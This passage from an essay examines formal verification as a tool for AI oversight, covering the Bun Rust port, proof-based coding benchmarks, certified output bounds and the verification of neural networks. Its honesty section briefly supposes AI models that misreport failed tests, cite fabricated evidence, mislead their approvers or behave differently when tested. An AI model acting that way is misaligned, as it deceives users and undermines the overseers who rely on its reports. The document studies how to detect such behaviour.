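The new version passed the whole suite but had 19 known regressions, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion in the Zig code added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig runs that assertion in every build, but release builds omit the Rust assertion that replaced it, so the released program never added the file.

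A proof that the two versions behave identically would have ruled out these regressions, but it would also have required the Rust version to keep the old bugs. The new release fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version, including one that leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time a long-running program used Bun to package its code. Someone has to decide which behaviours of the old program are requirements and which are mistakes.

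### Partial properties

Sumner chose Rust for a much narrower guarantee. Many of Bun's crashes happened because it used memory after freeing it or freed the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects code that could do either, unless the programmer marks the code as `unsafe`. This guarantee is the same for every program, so nobody had to specify what Bun does.

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, most of them single lines that deal with C or C++ code. The compiler can't check what that outside code does. The reviewing agents caught one case where Rust code passed memory to a C library that would need it later, then freed it immediately. The code had compiled without an error.

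A program can also be memory-safe but wrong. Given a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, the old version of Bun ignored the extra byte, while the Rust version crashed. The crash was memory-safe because the program stopped instead of reading memory it shouldn't.

### Formal methods as scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda of Stanford presents formal methods as a way to do this. Miranda is responding to a colleague's worry that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it. Miranda proposes that people read the claim, its definitions and its assumptions, and leave checking the argument to the machine. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but argues that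 checking whether a claim has been translated correctly takes far less work than checking its proof.

This is a strong case for delegating more mathematics and software to AI systems. Miranda extends it to most of what people care about, including love, arguing that probability theory can accommodate feelings and values. But a rich enough language could express many definitions of love, and choosing one would be the hard part. Miranda leaves that choice to people and suspects they can't outsource knowing what they want.

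Miranda is also a co-author of a proposal to change how developers measure coding ability. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that tests alone can't show that a program is correct. If a program fails on a random input with probability ε, it passes k random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 tests, this is

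> (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 90%.

Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for 189 small Lean tasks that came with specifications. Each model had up to 50 attempts to prove its program correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong. Claude proved 15% of its programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 19%. More than half of each model's programs passed the tests but had no proof either way. The researchers think most of those programs are correct, so the gap between passing the tests and being proved correct mainly reflects how weak the models were at proving, and newer models are much better.

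They also wrote specifications for six real bugs that the affected projects' own tests had missed. One was in the mathematics library SymPy, where a function for listing derangements (rearrangements that leave no item in its original place) compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. For the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, because that differs from [0, 1] in both positions. The specification exposes the bug by requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the original in every position, but a function that rejected all candidates would also satisfy it.

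Amrollahi and colleagues left that gap deliberately, because each specification targets one bug. The six specifications had a median length of 28 lines, which suggests that writing them is practical. However, they picked the six from about twenty attempts and knew each bug before they started. They accept that proofs don't eliminate specification errors, and they want experts to review each specification when a benchmark is built, so that the same reviewed specification can be used for every model tested later.

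### Following a policy and choosing one

A formal specification of a policy can separate the question of whether a system follows the rules from the question of whether the rules are good. Researchers have translated parts of HIPAA, the American health-privacy regulations, into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Min and colleagues give an example in which clauses about patients, their representatives and minors have to be applied together. Once the rules are in Cedar, software can apply them exactly, but legislators still have to decide whether a parent should see a teenager's records. According to Min and colleagues, nobody has yet formalized a complete set of regulations on this scale.

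### An attempt to specify honesty

A developer that has trained a successor to its current model has to decide whether the new model is honest and safe to deploy. No accepted definition settles that, and the old model is a poor specification because the new one should behave better. An attempt to specify "this model does not deceive its users" might read:

> For every conversation h and every response r the model can give to h, there is no claim c such that r leads the user to believe c, the model believes c is false, and the model gives r in order to make the user believe c.

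The logical structure is simple, but almost every term needs a decision:

| Term | What someone has to decide | Case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | Whether fiction and games are exceptions | A user asks the model to bluff at poker |
| Can give | Whether extremely unlikely responses count | A lie that occurs once in a billion conversations |
| User | Whether other readers count | The model helps a company write to its investors |
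| Leads to believe | Whether omissions and misleading truths count | A summary leaves out the failed tests |
| Believes | What a model's belief is and how to measure it | The model answers the same question differently in two languages |
| In order to | Whether the model needs a goal, or whether a trained habit is enough | The model cites fabricated evidence because raters used to approve of it |

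A specification could avoid referring to belief and purpose by forbidding all false claims. That rule would prohibit honest mistakes, permit true but misleading claims, and require a formal account of which claims are true.

Another option is to require consistency. If the model asserts a claim c to a user, it must also say that c is true when asked in a new conversation. Researchers can test this, but a model that tells everyone the same lie would pass. A model could also fail despite correctly reporting what it read in a user's file, because it has not seen the file in the new conversation.

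The author could also replace "deceives" with the verdict of a fixed checking program. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and runs the checking program on each finished one. Suppose that the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 0.60 and those that fail have 0.15. The remaining 0.25 could go either way, so

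> 0.60 ≤ P(the response passes) ≤ 0.85.

Unlike estimates from sampled responses, these bounds are certain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For 279 of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they certified that Llama 3.3 70B had a more than 10% chance of producing it.

Each certificate covers one prompt and a response of at most 32 tokens, and "toxic" means that a trained classifier scored the text at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee applies only to harm as the checking program defines it. Deception is harder to specify, because the program checks only the response, and deception also depends on what the model believes.

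Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably fill this gap. In the same work, two models wrote out their reasoning, including draft code, before completing a piece of code. When the draft was secure, the final answer still had a more than 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the networks themselves. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the most widely studied property, local robustness. For an image x₀ that a person has labelled, it requires that

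> for every image x within distance ε of x₀, the network gives x the same label.

A verifier can't try every such x, so it calculates a range for each number inside the network. The ranges are often too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple range arithmetic gives −4 to 4, but y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Better methods track how the numbers are related and split hard problems into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

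Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the problems that current verifiers attempt. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images. One set of problems covers two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. The researchers who proposed this set kept the networks to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. Some larger networks also contain vision transformers, but those problems involve only four or five input numbers. Claude wrote most of the second-place verifier in two months, so AI can speed up work on the tools, but someone still has to choose the property a verifier checks.

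*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that a mechanism researchers found inside a transformer for one input works the same way for nearby inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a shorter way to prove that a model performs well than running it on every example. For a model that writes simple stories, the errors in the proof were too large to give a useful bound on the whole network.

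| Work | Network | Property | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label after small changes to one or more pixels | Competition problem |
| Ladner and colleagues | Two small vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label after small changes to the image | Competition problem |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Artificial transformers, one with 1,218 parameters | A mechanism holds for nearby inputs | Up to four layers |
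| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Story-writing model, 33 million parameters | A limit on the model's error | Useful for single layers only |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Language models, 4 billion to 70 billion parameters | Probability that a response passes a check | One prompt at a time, short responses |

Language models are hard to verify because they accept so many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to a model's answers may have to try every input. A proof is practical only if the inputs have a compact description that the verifier can use. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for large language models cover things like filters around the model, samples of prompts or logs of its actions, but not the network's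 own worst-case behaviour.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a more basic reason to expect limits. If people could formalize what a correct output is, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." This is often true of recognizing pedestrians, but not of every task. Lean defines exactly what counts as a proof, and mathematicians still need neural networks to find proofs.

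### Evidence without a formal specification

People can verify some claims that have no formal specification. Bun has no complete specification, but people have good evidence that the Rust version works. Since the port, automated tools have run its parsers on unusual inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. This doesn't prove that no bugs remain, but it is a good reason to use the program for ordinary work.

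Experiments can provide similar evidence about deception without a general definition of belief. A tester could give an AI agent a programming task it can't finish, ask whether its program passes the tests, and then run the tests to check the answer. As with the self-driving car, 3,000 independent runs without a false report would be good evidence that the rate of false reports is below 1 in 1,000 in similar situations. They would be much weaker evidence about situations where the agent has more to gain by lying, or about a model that can tell when people are testing it.

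Disagreement between experts is useful evidence too. If two researchers working independently disagree about whether an alignment method will work, they can look for an assumption they disagree on and design an experiment to test it. Agreement is less reassuring if both relied on the same AI-written argument, since training for approval can teach models to mislead the people who approve their work.

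Miranda's point about short claims also helps outside mathematics. A reviewer could ask an AI system to divide a long proposal for an alignment method into claims such as these:

| Claim | How people can check it |
|---|---|
| The theorem behind the method is true | Read the formal statement and let Lean check the proof |
| The code carries out the method | Test it, or prove that it meets a reviewed specification |
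| The method halved the rate of false reports | Have another team repeat the experiment |
| It will also work on a more capable model | Compare similar methods' records and ask independent experts |
| The remaining risk is worth taking | Decide whose interests count and how much risk is acceptable |

"This model is safe to deploy" is a shorter claim than Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is hard to verify because no proof checker connects it to the evidence and people disagree about what "safe" requires. Dividing a safety proposal into parts helps because machines and repeated experiments can check the theorem, the code and the measured results. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on whether the method will work on a more capable model and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
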